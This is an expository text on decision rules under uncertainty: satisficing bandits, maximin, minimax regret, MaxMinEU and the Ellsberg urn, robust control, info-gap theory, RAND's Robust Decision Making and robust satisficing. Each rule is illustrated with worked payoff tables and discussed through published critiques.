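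Researchers usually score the agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it gets and what the best option would have given it. If m* is the highest average, each play of arm i adds

m* − mᵢ

to the expected total. An agent with low regret on this measure can never quite stop experimenting, because an arm that has done badly so far might still be the best. Its total regret has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays.

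For *satisfaction in mean reward*, the agent sets a threshold M and counts an arm as satisfying if mᵢ ≥ M. A play of arm i now adds

max(M − mᵢ, 0)

so the agent loses nothing by playing a satisfying arm that is not the best. Reverdy and colleagues also let the agent choose how sure it needs to be. If it accepts a probability δ of being wrong, it incurs no regret once it is more than 1 − δ confident that its arm is satisfying. It can then settle on an arm after a limited number of trials, and its total regret need not keep growing.

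Their other version, *satisfaction in instantaneous reward*, concerns single rewards. An arm is satisfying if the probability that one reward reaches M is at least a second threshold Π, and regret measures how far that probability falls short of Π. This version suits an animal for which each choice has to provide a full day's food, while the first suits one that eats many small meals a day and needs only a high enough total.

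In the example below, rewards follow normal distributions and M is 7. The last column shows what happens if the agent raises M to 11.

| Arm | Average | Standard deviation | Usual regret per play | Mean-reward satisficing regret per play | Chance of at least 7 | Chance of at least 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 46% |
| Q | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 84% | 0.1% |
| R | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | under 0.01% | about 0 |

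An agent that satisfices in mean reward is equally satisfied with P and Q, although P's rewards vary ten times as much. If the agent instead wants an 80% chance of a reward of at least 7 on each play, only Q qualifies. Reverdy and colleagues call this second version "robust", but it protects the agent only against ordinary variation in an arm's rewards. Both versions assume that the reward distributions stay fixed, so neither protects the agent if they change.

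The second version does not always favor caution either. When M is 11, the agent is most likely to get a satisfactory payment from P, the most variable arm. Byron describes a bettor at a racetrack who would be satisfied with winning more than $100, or with losing $10 in the attempt, but not with a smaller win or with keeping the money. Under Simon's rule, this bettor should back a horse with a 4% chance of winning. Likewise, an agent that needs at least 90 from the earlier table can get it only from A, which is also the maximizer's choice and yields nothing in State 4.

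## Robustness: rules that guard against a range of models

An agent that fears getting nothing from option A in State 4 needs a rule that checks how each option performs when the best guess is wrong. Several rules for choosing a robust option do this, but they measure performance differently and cover different ranges of states or models, so they can lead to different choices even in a table with three options.

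### Worst payoffs and largest regrets

*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, uses no probabilities. The agent picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest. In the earlier table, the lowest payoffs are 0 for A, 45 for B and 20 for C, so the agent picks B.

Theorists often describe this as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who sees the agent's choice and then selects the state that is worst for the agent. Real weather and markets don't select states to harm the agent, and a maximin agent can give up a lot to guard against the worst case. Even if it thought State 4 had a one-in-a-million chance, it would trade B for an option that yields 46 in every state, gaining 1 unit in State 4 and losing 14, 9 and 4 in the other three.

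An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. *Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 35 | 0 | 25 | 35 |

The agent picks C, which is best only in State 3 but is never more than 35 behind the best option. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule to elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

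*Games Against Nature* (1951), an early study by the mathematician John Milnor, compares such rules by the conditions they satisfy. One condition is that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in some state should not change the agent's choice. Maximin violates this condition. Suppose the agent will receive a bonus of 100 in States 2, 3 and 4, whatever it chooses. The lowest payoffs are now 100 for A, 60 for B and 80 for C, so an agent using maximin switches from B to A. Minimax regret satisfies the condition because it compares payoffs within the same state, where the bonus cancels out.

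But adding an option the agent would not choose can change how minimax regret ranks the others. Let option D yield 70 in State 2 and nothing in any other state. D's largest regret is 100, so the agent will not choose it. D raises the best payoff in State 2 from 55 to 70, though, which raises C's largest regret from 35 to 50. B's stays at 40, so the agent now prefers B to C. Officials may have reason to take D into account, since they are blamed for passing up whatever else was on offer, but an agent that cares only about its payoffs has no reason to let D affect its choice between B and C.

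### Several probability distributions at once

Maximin and minimax regret both ignore whatever the agent knows about probabilities. Under ambiguity the agent usually knows something, since the evidence rules out some probability distributions but not others. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) analyzed a rule, now often called *MaxMinEU*, that uses this knowledge. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution it considers plausible, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

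Suppose the agent is sure that State 2 has a probability of 0.2 but suspects that its guess of 0.6 for State 1 is too high. It considers three distributions.

| Probabilities of States 1 to 4 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 70.5 | 56.5 | 60 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 51 | 54 | 52 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 44 |

The last row contains the lowest figure in each column, and B's is the highest of these, so the agent picks B. MaxMinEU would be the same as maximizing expected utility if the agent considered only one distribution, and the same as maximin if it considered every possible distribution, including those that make one state certain.

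Gilboa and Schmeidler arrived at the rule by weakening a condition behind expected utility. The standard condition is that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third gamble. They require this only when the third gamble is a guaranteed outcome. They also add *uncertainty aversion*, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet these and a few routine conditions chooses as though it had one utility function and a set of distributions and followed MaxMinEU. The set is derived from the agent's preferences, as the single distribution is in Savage's theorem, so a large set may reflect a cautious temperament as much as poor evidence.

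### Ellsberg's urn

The urn that Binmore describes is a familiar illustration of uncertainty aversion. The original version, from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and you choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
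|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No expected utility maximizer can have both preferences. Preferring I to II requires

P(red) > P(black)

and preferring IV to III requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. These preferences also violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires that if two options have the same payoff in some state, the size of that payoff not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in what both bets pay on yellow.

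MaxMinEU permits both preferences, as the last column shows. Maximin does not explain them, because every bet might pay nothing and a maximin agent is therefore indifferent among them. Minimax regret does not explain them either, because the regrets in the first pair are the same as those in the second.

The urn also shows why an agent might want to mix options. A bet on either black or yellow could have no chance of winning. If you toss a fair coin to choose between them, your chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow, the same as for a bet on red. An expected utility maximizer who is indifferent between black and yellow gains nothing from tossing the coin.

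Someone who makes the usual choices, and plays each bet on a separate draw, will win $100 on average from the pair, whatever the urn's unknown mix of colors. Someone who backs black both times, with bets II and IV, will average between $67 and $133, depending on the mix. So the usual choices cost nothing on average unless the chooser had some way of telling which color was more common.

Ellsberg tried these questions on colleagues, including several leading decision theorists. Some followed Savage's postulates, and others violated them and felt guilty about it. Some people stood by choices that violated the postulates even after careful thought, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. The survey was informal and the bets were hypothetical, but the result counts against the defense that reasonable people accept the postulates on reflection. It does not show that violating them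 leads to better outcomes, and Ellsberg did not say that it does.

Ellsberg thought that choosing by the worst reasonable expectation alone would waste the agent's evidence. He suggested that a cautious person scores each option by

ρ × (expected utility on the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best guess. With the three distributions above, A scores 31.5 + 39ρ and B scores 51.5 + 5ρ. The agent therefore takes A if ρ is above about 0.59 and B if it is lower. As the agent gathers evidence, ρ rises and the rule approaches expected utility.

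Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best guess already includes them at their proper weight. His cautious person replies that the best guess rests on very little evidence and may change from one hour to the next, while the person can state the lowest reasonable expectation with more assurance. This reply is persuasive when it describes the agent's evidence correctly. But a best guess can be firm even when the range around it is wide, and then the objection seems stronger.

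### Robust control

A MaxMinEU agent has to decide which distributions to consider. Hansen and Sargent borrowed a different approach from control theory. The agent starts with one model, q, and imagines that Nature can replace it with any other distribution, p. Nature pays a cost for doing this that depends on how different p is from q. The measure of difference is *relative entropy*:

R(p||q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ)

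It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart from data. The agent scores each option by the lowest total that Nature can achieve:

minimum over p of { E_p[u] + (1/λ) R(p||q) }

E_p[u] is the option's expected utility under p, and λ measures how much the agent distrusts its model. The penalty for distorting q shrinks as λ grows, so p stays close to q when λ is small.

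Nature's best reply is to multiply each state's probability by exp(−λu), which favors states where the option does badly, and then divide by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant is Z = E_q[exp(−λu)]. Each ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is then −λuᵢ − ln Z, so the cost comes to −E_p[u] − (1/λ) ln Z. Adding this to E_p[u] leaves

score = −(1/λ) ln E_q[exp(−λu)]

This closed form lets the agent score an option from its own model without searching through all the alternative models. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* derives it in more detail.

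| Value of λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 70.5 | 56.5 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 62.1 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| 0.05 | 32.4 | 55.8 | 41.4 |
| Very large | 0 | 45 | 20 |

The first row is expected utility and the last is maximin. The agent's choice changes from A to B when λ is about 0.0165.

For option A with λ at 0.05, Nature raises the probability of State 4 from 10% to 50% and cuts that of State 1 from 60% to 2%. For option B, whose payoffs are much more even, the probability of State 1 falls only to 49%. These distributions are used to test how much damage a wrong model could do to each option. They are not predictions, since an agent cannot believe both at once.

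The score also gives the agent a guarantee. Since it is the lowest total Nature can achieve, the true expected utility under any p must be at least

score − (1/λ) R(p||q)

The most pessimistic of the three distributions in the MaxMinEU example has a relative entropy of about 0.44 from the agent's best guess. With λ at 0.05, the guarantee for B under that distribution is 55.8 − 20 × 0.44, or about 47, while B's actual expected utility is 51.5.

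Hansen and Sargent tested the method on a simple model of an economy in which a central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output steady. They compared the best policy for the model as written with two robust policies designed for greater distrust of the model. The ordinary policy did best when the model was right, but its performance fell faster as the model became more distorted, and the robust policies then did better. The test shows that the method works as designed against distortions it generates itself, but a real economy might differ from the model in other ways.

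QuantEcon shows that when an option's utilities are normally distributed, the score reduces to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. In that case, robust control amounts to hedging. Not every robust rule hedges, however. A minimax regret agent, for example, picks C from the table, although C's payoffs vary far more than B's.

Robust control and MaxMinEU also treat Ellsberg's urn differently. The expression inside robust control's logarithm is a sum with one term for each state, so if two bets pay the same on yellow, the yellow term cannot affect which bet scores higher. A robust control agent with a single model of the three colors therefore obeys the sure-thing principle and cannot make the usual pair of choices. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that this principle is exactly what separates robust control from other members of a broad family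 of cautious rules that includes MaxMinEU. Because robust control obeys the principle, many robust choices also maximize expected utility under a different utility function.

The method does explain a second experiment of Ellsberg's, which uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people are indifferent between the colors but would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. An agent will do the same if it averages in the ordinary way over known chances and applies the robust formula only where it has to rely on its own model.

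*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches for an agent that has several models and fears that all of them are wrong. The agent calculates the robust control score under each model and uses the lowest. With the three distributions above and λ at 0.01, A's score drops from 31.5 to about 25 and C's from 44 to 41, while B's barely changes. When the agent has no fear of misspecification, λ is close to zero and the combined rule becomes MaxMinEU. On this analysis, an ordinary MaxMinEU agent is cautious about which of its models is right but not about the possibility that all of them are wrong.

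### Which models to guard against

An agent that adopts one of these rules still has to choose a set of distributions or a value of λ, and that choice can determine which option it picks. Suppose a MaxMinEU agent considers distributions that move some probability from State 1 and divide it equally between States 3 and 4. The agent picks A if the lowest probability it allows for State 1 is 0.44, but B if it allows 0.43. An agent that could not justify a single probability for State 1 may find it no easier to justify a lower limit.

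Choosing λ is just as difficult, partly because its effect depends on the agent's units of utility. If the agent doubled all the payoffs in the table, it would have to halve λ to make the same choices. Strzalecki suggests measuring λ by how much an agent will give up to bet on the urn with known contents. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. A bet on the known urn is worth 50. With λ at 0.01, a bet on the unknown urn is worth about 38 to the agent. With λ at 0.05, it is worth about 14, which few people would consider reasonable caution. Because this method measures how cautious an agent already is, it can't determine which λ the agent should use.

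Hansen and Sargent propose that the agent should worry only about models that its data could not easily rule out. Suppose the agent in the table has records of 20 similar cases, in which State 1 occurred 12 times and State 4 twice. With λ at 0.05, the worst case for A gives State 4 a probability of 50%, which would make two occurrences in 20 extremely unlikely. With λ at 0.01, the worst case gives State 1 a probability of 41% and State 4 a probability of 19%, which the records do not clearly exclude. So 0.01 is the more sensible value, and the agent should take A. An agent could also lower λ as experience confirms its model. Using data to set λ is probably the best answer to the charge that λ is arbitrary, but it requires records, and there are none in Knight's nearly unique situations, where people most want a robust rule.

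Mogensen and Thorstad raise a different objection, that MaxMinEU gives extreme distributions too much influence and ignores moderate ones. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well if markets behave as in textbooks and about equally badly if markets fail severely, but the first does much better if markets fail moderately. Suppose the first policy yields 80, 70 and 20 in those three states, and the second yields 80, 30 and 26. The agent has three models, each giving a different state a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each.

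| Model | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook markets likely | 73 | 69.6 |
| Moderate failure likely | 66 | 34.6 |
| Severe failure likely | 31 | 31.8 |

A MaxMinEU agent picks the second policy because its expected utility is 0.8 higher under one model, even though it is more than 31 lower under another. Most people would call the first policy more robust.

Supporters of caution can answer this objection with a less extreme rule. If the agent's best guess gives the three states equal probabilities, Ellsberg's formula favors the first policy whenever ρ is above about 0.07. Robust control with the same guess and λ at 0.05 also favors it, by about 39 to 35. The objection is therefore serious for MaxMinEU and maximin, but it does not defeat every rule that gives extra weight to bad cases.

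*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a 2010 paper by Gilboa and colleagues, defends MaxMinEU. It calls the choice of one option over another "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the agent's set. By this standard the agent cannot rank A, B and C, since each beats each of the others under at least one of the agent's three distributions. The agent still has to pick something, and MaxMinEU provides a complete ranking that never contradicts the objective one. This makes MaxMinEU permissible but not compulsory, because a bold agent that chose by the highest expected utility in each column would also never contradict the objective ranking, and it would pick A.

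None of these rules protects an agent from possibilities it has left out. In robust control, Nature cannot put any weight on a state to which q assigns zero probability, because the relative entropy would be infinite. Changing λ therefore cannot add a missing fifth column to the table. Ellsberg's rule favors familiar activities over new ones, since people think they know the risks of what they already do, but he warned that this confidence may come from overlooking "some treacherous possibilities". An agent following a cautious rule can thus keep doing something dangerous because it has never questioned its safety.

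### Robust rules still maximize

Under each of these rules, the agent chooses the option with the highest score. The score is the lowest payoff for maximin, the lowest expected utility for MaxMinEU, the expected utility plus Nature's cost for robust control, and the negative of the largest regret for minimax regret. None of these rules lets the agent stop at an option that is good enough. A MaxMinEU agent would give up B, whose lowest expected utility is 51.5, for an option whose lowest expected utility was 51.6.

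These rules also require at least as much calculation as ordinary maximizing. For the table, a MaxMinEU agent with three distributions has to calculate nine expected utilities, while a maximizer calculates three. Simon's satisficer saved effort by not examining every option, but a robust agent can do this only if it also adopts a threshold.

Mogensen and Thorstad find no strict logical connection between robustness and satisficing. Their example is Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, which picks the option that maximizes expected utility under the largest share of all possible probability distributions. The rule is meant to avoid dependence on any single distribution, but it scores options only by how often they come first, so an option that came a close second under every distribution would score zero.

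## Robust satisficing: good enough across the widest range of cases

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of cases, whereas Starr's criterion favors the option that is most often best. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice for agents that cannot put meaningful probabilities on what may happen.

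"What Makes a Good Decision?" uses as its main example a student choosing among half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to list everything that matters, weight each item, score every college on each one and add up the weighted scores. But the scores are guesses, a seventeen-year-old's priorities may change, and nobody can predict whether the student will like a roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. The student could assign probabilities to these possibilities but would be inventing most of them.

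Schwartz and colleagues suggest asking instead what would be a good enough college experience and which college would provide it under the widest range of conditions. Suppose the student cares most about field biology, and Brown has three field biologists while Swarthmore has one. Brown is the more robust choice because the student could still study the subject there if one biologist left. The student can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave. Similarly, someone who wants $1 million at retirement can ask which investment strategy would reach that sum under the widest range of conditions, instead of which has the highest expected return.

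Simon recommended satisficing because people cannot do all the calculations that maximizing requires. Schwartz and colleagues base their case on missing information, which more processing power cannot supply. If they are right, their argument applies to very capable agents too, although such agents may be better at finding information.

### Counting the states that are good enough

The simplest version of the rule counts the states in which each option meets the threshold. In the running example, A yields 100, 50, 5 and 0 in the four states, B yields 60, 55, 50 and 45, and C yields 80, 20, 60 and 20.

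| Threshold | States where A is good enough | States where B is good enough | States where C is good enough | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |

Each option wins at some threshold, so the agent needs a good reason for the threshold it sets. Sometimes it has one, as when a borrower will lose their house unless they repay 40, or a company needs a certain return to keep up with its competitors.

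Without such a reason, counting can lead to perverse choices. Suppose a new option, E, yields 59 in every state. An agent with a threshold of 60 gives E a count of zero and still takes C, which yields 20 in two of the four states. With a threshold of 59, the agent would take E. Counting therefore makes sense mainly when falling just short of the threshold is much worse than just meeting it.

Schwartz and colleagues also recommend robustness for choices where the threshold matters less. A student choosing among excellent colleges may be more uncertain about each one than the colleges differ from one another, so the student can't tell which is best. The colleges may still differ in how good they would be if things went wrong, so the student can choose on that basis. This seems sensible, but a maximizer who saw no difference in expected utility could break the tie in the same way.

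### Info-gap robustness

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, formalized robust satisficing as *info-gap decision theory*. The name refers to the gap between what an agent knows and what it needs to know. The agent starts from its best estimate and asks how wrong that could be before an option stopped being acceptable:

robustness(option) = the largest h such that the option meets the threshold in every case within distance h of the estimate

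The agent then picks the most robust option. Researchers have applied the method to many problems, including endangered species, forest management, monetary policy and shipping container inspection.

In the running example, the estimate is the row of probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Let h be the share of probability that might be in the wrong place, and suppose the agent requires a certain expected utility. State 1 is the best state for every option, so the worst error of size h moves that much probability from State 1 to whichever state is worst for the option. For errors up to 0.6, this lowers the expected utilities to

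A: 70.5 − 100h

B: 56.5 − 15h

C: 60 − 60h

Setting each expression equal to the threshold and solving for h gives the option's robustness.

| Required expected utility | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Robustness of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 55 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 70.5 | 0 | not acceptable | not acceptable |

The last row shows why advocates of info-gap distrust maximizing. Any error in the wrong direction will leave an agent short if it counts on getting 70.5 from A. An agent that needs only 50 can choose B and tolerate an error of 0.43. But at thresholds above about 54, A is the most robust option, so a robust satisficer makes the same choice as a maximizer.

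One of the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich's two main objections to the theory is that it is an instance of maximin, not an alternative to it. The theory's choice can be described as a game in which the agent names an option and a distance h, and Nature then picks any case within that distance. The agent scores h if the option meets the threshold and nothing if it does not. An agent that uses maximin in this game will name the most robust option and, as h, its robustness.

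His more serious objection is that the analysis is local. It measures the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure and ignores everything beyond. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* identifies this measure with the *radius of stability*, an established concept. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be far from the truth, so the agent may learn very little from how the option performs near it.

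Suppose an engineer must choose a floor for a machine that will run at one constant speed. The best estimate is 20 turns a second, but any speed up to 100 is possible. The first floor is safe between 10 and 30 turns a second. The second is safe at every speed except those between 25 and 27, where it vibrates too much. The first floor's robustness is 10 and the second's is 5, so info-gap ranks the first higher, although the second is safe over a range nearly five times as wide. Sniedovich makes the general point that info-gap does not select the decision that is satisfactory over the widest range, in a review of the paper by Schwartz and colleagues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010).

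Ben-Haim, Schwartz and Dacso give two reasons for distinguishing robust satisficing from worst-case reasoning. First, an agent may be unable to identify the worst outcome, and then the worst-case rule gives no guidance. Second, the student who picks Brown wants a good enough result in many possible situations, rather than a tolerable one in the worst situation. Both are fair replies to the comparison with ordinary maximin. If errors can be of any size, every option may have a disastrous worst case, but info-gap can still rank the options.

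Neither reply removes the objection about locality. The estimate may be the best the agent has, and it is useful to know how wrong it can be. But preferring the option that tolerates the larger error makes most sense if small errors are more plausible than large ones, or if that option also tolerates every error its rivals do. The college example, unlike the machine example, meets the second condition, because Brown's program could survive any number of departures that Swarthmore's could.

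### Robust Decision Making and a study of climate policy

*Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which the American research institute RAND developed around 2000, examines cases far from any central estimate. Planners had long tested their strategies against two or three scenarios. RDM simulates each strategy by computer in a great many futures, then searches the results for the conditions under which the strategy does badly. Mogensen and Thorstad, who focus on RDM, note that its developers accept expected utility maximization when risks are well defined. Under deep uncertainty, the developers look for strategies with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but they do not say how small the regret must be.

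An early application was Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*. They asked whether governments that want to reduce carbon emissions should tax them, subsidize cleaner technology, or do both. Standard economics favors the tax alone unless markets fail in some way, and nobody knew how large the relevant failures were. The study compared three policies:

- The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but returns to $100 if the world economy stops growing.
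- The subsidy pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends when that technology has more than half the market, or after 15 years if its share has not reached 20%.
- The combined policy uses both.

Robalino and Lempert modeled an economy in which many producers choose among high-, medium- and low-emission energy sources. The producers differ in what they want from a technology and in how much risk they will accept. They learn about a new technology from others who have used it, and it may become cheaper as more producers adopt it.

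Most of the model's parameters could take a wide range of values. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations that reproduced the energy market and emissions of the mid-1990s and did not result in new technologies spreading implausibly fast. A computer search found 1,611 such combinations. In a sample of the futures these combinations produced, yearly emissions during the twenty-first century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

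Robalino and Lempert varied five parameters and held the others at their average values, because comparing policies across every dimension would have taken too long and been hard to interpret. Four of the five strongly affected the future market share of clean technology: how much its cost falls with use, how much producers learn from each other, how averse they are to risk, and how much their preferences differ. The fifth was the damage from climate change. In each scenario, they measured a policy's regret as the difference between the present value of total economic output from 1995 to 2045 under that policy and under the best policy.

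The subsidy alone was never a good choice. The tax alone did best when producers were much alike, learned little from each other and gained little from wider use of the technology. When these differences and benefits were larger, the combined policy did best. A subsidy persuades the keenest producers to adopt a technology early, which lowers its cost and gives everyone else information about it. Most of these benefits go to others, so without a subsidy too few producers adopt early.

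Robalino and Lempert then worked out what a government would have to believe to prefer each policy. It should choose the combined policy if it puts odds of about 1 to 2 on these wider benefits being important. They also searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples. Apart from the cases already identified, the tax alone did better only where there was no learning, where there was little learning and producers had identical preferences, or where energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, the results varied too much from run to run to show a difference.

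The study is a good example of how to find the assumptions a decision depends on. It acknowledges that its model is crude, that the model probably describes producers' learning poorly, and that it cannot determine how large a subsidy should be. The study also provides less support for robust satisficing than its place in this literature suggests. It sets no threshold for an acceptable result, and it ends by comparing the expected output of two policies under different probabilities, an analysis that a maximizer unsure of its probabilities could also use.

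### Limiting how fast performance falls

An option that meets its threshold over a wide range may still fail badly outside it. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, address this with a model that limits how far performance can fall below the threshold. The agent has an estimated distribution, usually taken from data, and sets a threshold τ for expected utility. For each option it finds the smallest k, no lower than zero, such that

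τ − (expected utility under P) ≤ k × (distance of P from the estimate)

for every possible distribution P. Long and colleagues call k the option's *fragility*, and the agent picks the option with the lowest k. (They write the model for costs, so their inequality has the opposite sign.)

Their practical versions use the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The states in the running example have no natural distances between them, so it is simpler to use the share of probability that has to move. With a threshold of 55, fragility is about 74 for A, 12.5 for B and about 52 for C, so the agent picks B. Info-gap with the same threshold picks A, because A stays above 55 for slightly larger errors than B does. But once A falls below 55, it loses 10 units for every further tenth of probability that moves away from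 State 1, compared with 1.5 for B.

An agent using this model does not need to decide in advance how wrong its estimate might be. A common alternative, similar to MaxMinEU, guards against every distribution within a fixed distance of the estimate. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) points out that an agent that doubts its estimate will find it hard to set that distance. A threshold is easier to interpret. Long and colleagues suggest setting it slightly below the best result available under the estimate. An agent willing to give up 20% of A's estimated 70.5 has a threshold of 56.4 and picks B. One willing to give up 15% picks C, and one willing to give up only 10% has to pick A.

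*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies the same idea to actual outcomes instead of expected values. For example, a company might want to keep its costs within a budget, and to keep any overrun as small as possible for a given forecast error.

In studies of investment portfolios and supply-network stock levels, Long and colleagues found that the model improved performance on new data and so reduced the optimizer's curse. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that the model's solutions in those studies were better than solutions that guard against a fixed set of distributions. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, compared the model with choosing whatever did best on past data. The model's advantage was greatest when data were scarce or when the true distribution had shifted since they were collected.

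Li and colleagues also prove a bound that shows a drawback of this protection. The chosen option's true expected cost is at most the target cost plus k times the distance between the true distribution and the data. As the data increase and this distance shrinks to zero, the bound guarantees only that the cost will meet the target. An agent that accepted costs 10% above the estimated minimum may therefore continue to incur costs up to 10% higher than necessary, while a maximizer with the same data would approach the minimum.

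These results are the strongest evidence for any version of robust satisficing, but they mainly support the robust part. *Robust Conic Satisficing* describes comparisons on standard machine learning problems in which researchers chose the threshold by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out data. A threshold chosen this way is tuned for the best average performance rather than set at a level where anyone is content to stop.

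### Whether measuring robustness requires probabilities

Robust satisficing is meant for agents that cannot justify a set of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the approach uses probabilities anyway. To say that one option is satisfactory in more cases than another, an agent needs a way to measure sets of cases. A measure that treats all cases alike looks very much like a probability distribution that makes them equally likely.

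Counting the states in which an option is good enough amounts to treating every state as equally likely. With a threshold of 60, C is good enough in two of the four states, so it scores 1/2. It would get the same score if the agent assigned each state a probability of 1/4 and maximized expected utility, with a utility of 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for any other. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues noted this equivalence when they proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972. An agent that counts states because it distrusts its estimate of 0.6 for State 1 has in effect replaced that estimate with 0.25, for which it has no better evidence.

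The agent could measure sets of probability distributions instead of sets of states, as Starr did when he gave every distribution equal weight. In the running example, B has the highest expected utility under more than half of all possible distributions over the four states, and A does under fewer than a fifth, so the domain criterion picks B. But Savage had already objected to putting probabilities on probabilities. If an agent gives equal weight to two distributions, one that assigns State 1 a probability of 0.2 and another that assigns it 0.6, it acts as though the probability were 0.4, which means it is using a single distribution after all.

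Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that a measure over distributions is a probability measure only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the right state of mind is also vague, and that a set of distributions represents it better than any one member could. On that view, none of the distributions is correct, so a measure over them is not a measure of how likely each is to be correct.

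They are not sure this reply succeeds, and it does seem fragile. As they point out, writers on deep uncertainty often say that the probabilities are unknown, which implies that there are correct ones. The reply also doesn't help an agent that counts states, since exactly one state will turn out to be real. RDM studies usually work with possible futures rather than distributions, so they face this second problem too.

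The objection has less force when one option is satisfactory wherever its rivals are. At a threshold of 40, B is good enough in every state where A or C is, so it is the safest choice whatever the probabilities. The same is true of C at 60 and A at 90. Schwartz and colleagues can therefore correctly say that the student needs no probabilities to see that Brown is more robust in this respect. At a threshold of 55, however, B is good enough in States 1 and 2, and C is good enough in States 1 and 3. If the agent splits State 2 into two states, depending on whether it rains, B is good enough in three states and C in only two. If it splits State 3 instead, C comes out ahead. The agent can't settle such cases without deciding how much weight to give each state.

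### Why satisfactory and not best

Mogensen and Thorstad's other challenge is that a concern for robustness does not explain why there should be a threshold for being good enough. Starr's criterion has no threshold and selects the option that is most often best. An advocate of robust satisficing therefore has to explain why it is better to choose the option that is most often good enough.

They answer by treating each probability distribution in the agent's set as a voter. The domain criterion works like *plurality voting*, in which each voter names one favorite. Robust satisficing works like *approval voting*, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

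Under plurality voting, a popular option can lose if it is split into similar versions. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combination wins. But if we replace it with two versions that differ only in the size of the subsidy, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this, because voters who like one version will usually approve the other as well. Vote splitting matters even more for an agent than for an electorate, because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like, and the probability distributions that take the place of voters cannot vote tactically to compensate.

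Approval voting avoids the defect only if the standard for approval stays the same when the list of options changes. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject regret, the usual measure in RDM. Suppose the agent in the running example calls an option satisfactory in a state if it is within 35 units of the best one there. C is satisfactory in all four states and B in three. Adding option D, which scores 70 in State 2, makes C unsatisfactory in that state, so C now only ties with B. D upset minimax regret's ranking in much the same way. With a fixed threshold of, say, 40 units of utility, adding D would not change the other options' scores.

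RDM's developers defend using regret because decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish later compared with the alternatives they rejected. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, and they raise a further objection about policies meant to prevent catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it. In that case every policy would have zero regret, even though the outcome would not be satisfactory.

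An agent with a fixed threshold can also accept free improvements, which avoids the main difficulty with Slote's view. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that being robustly satisfactory is necessary but not sufficient for an option to be a rational choice, so an agent with several equally robust options can still reject any that is plainly worse than another.

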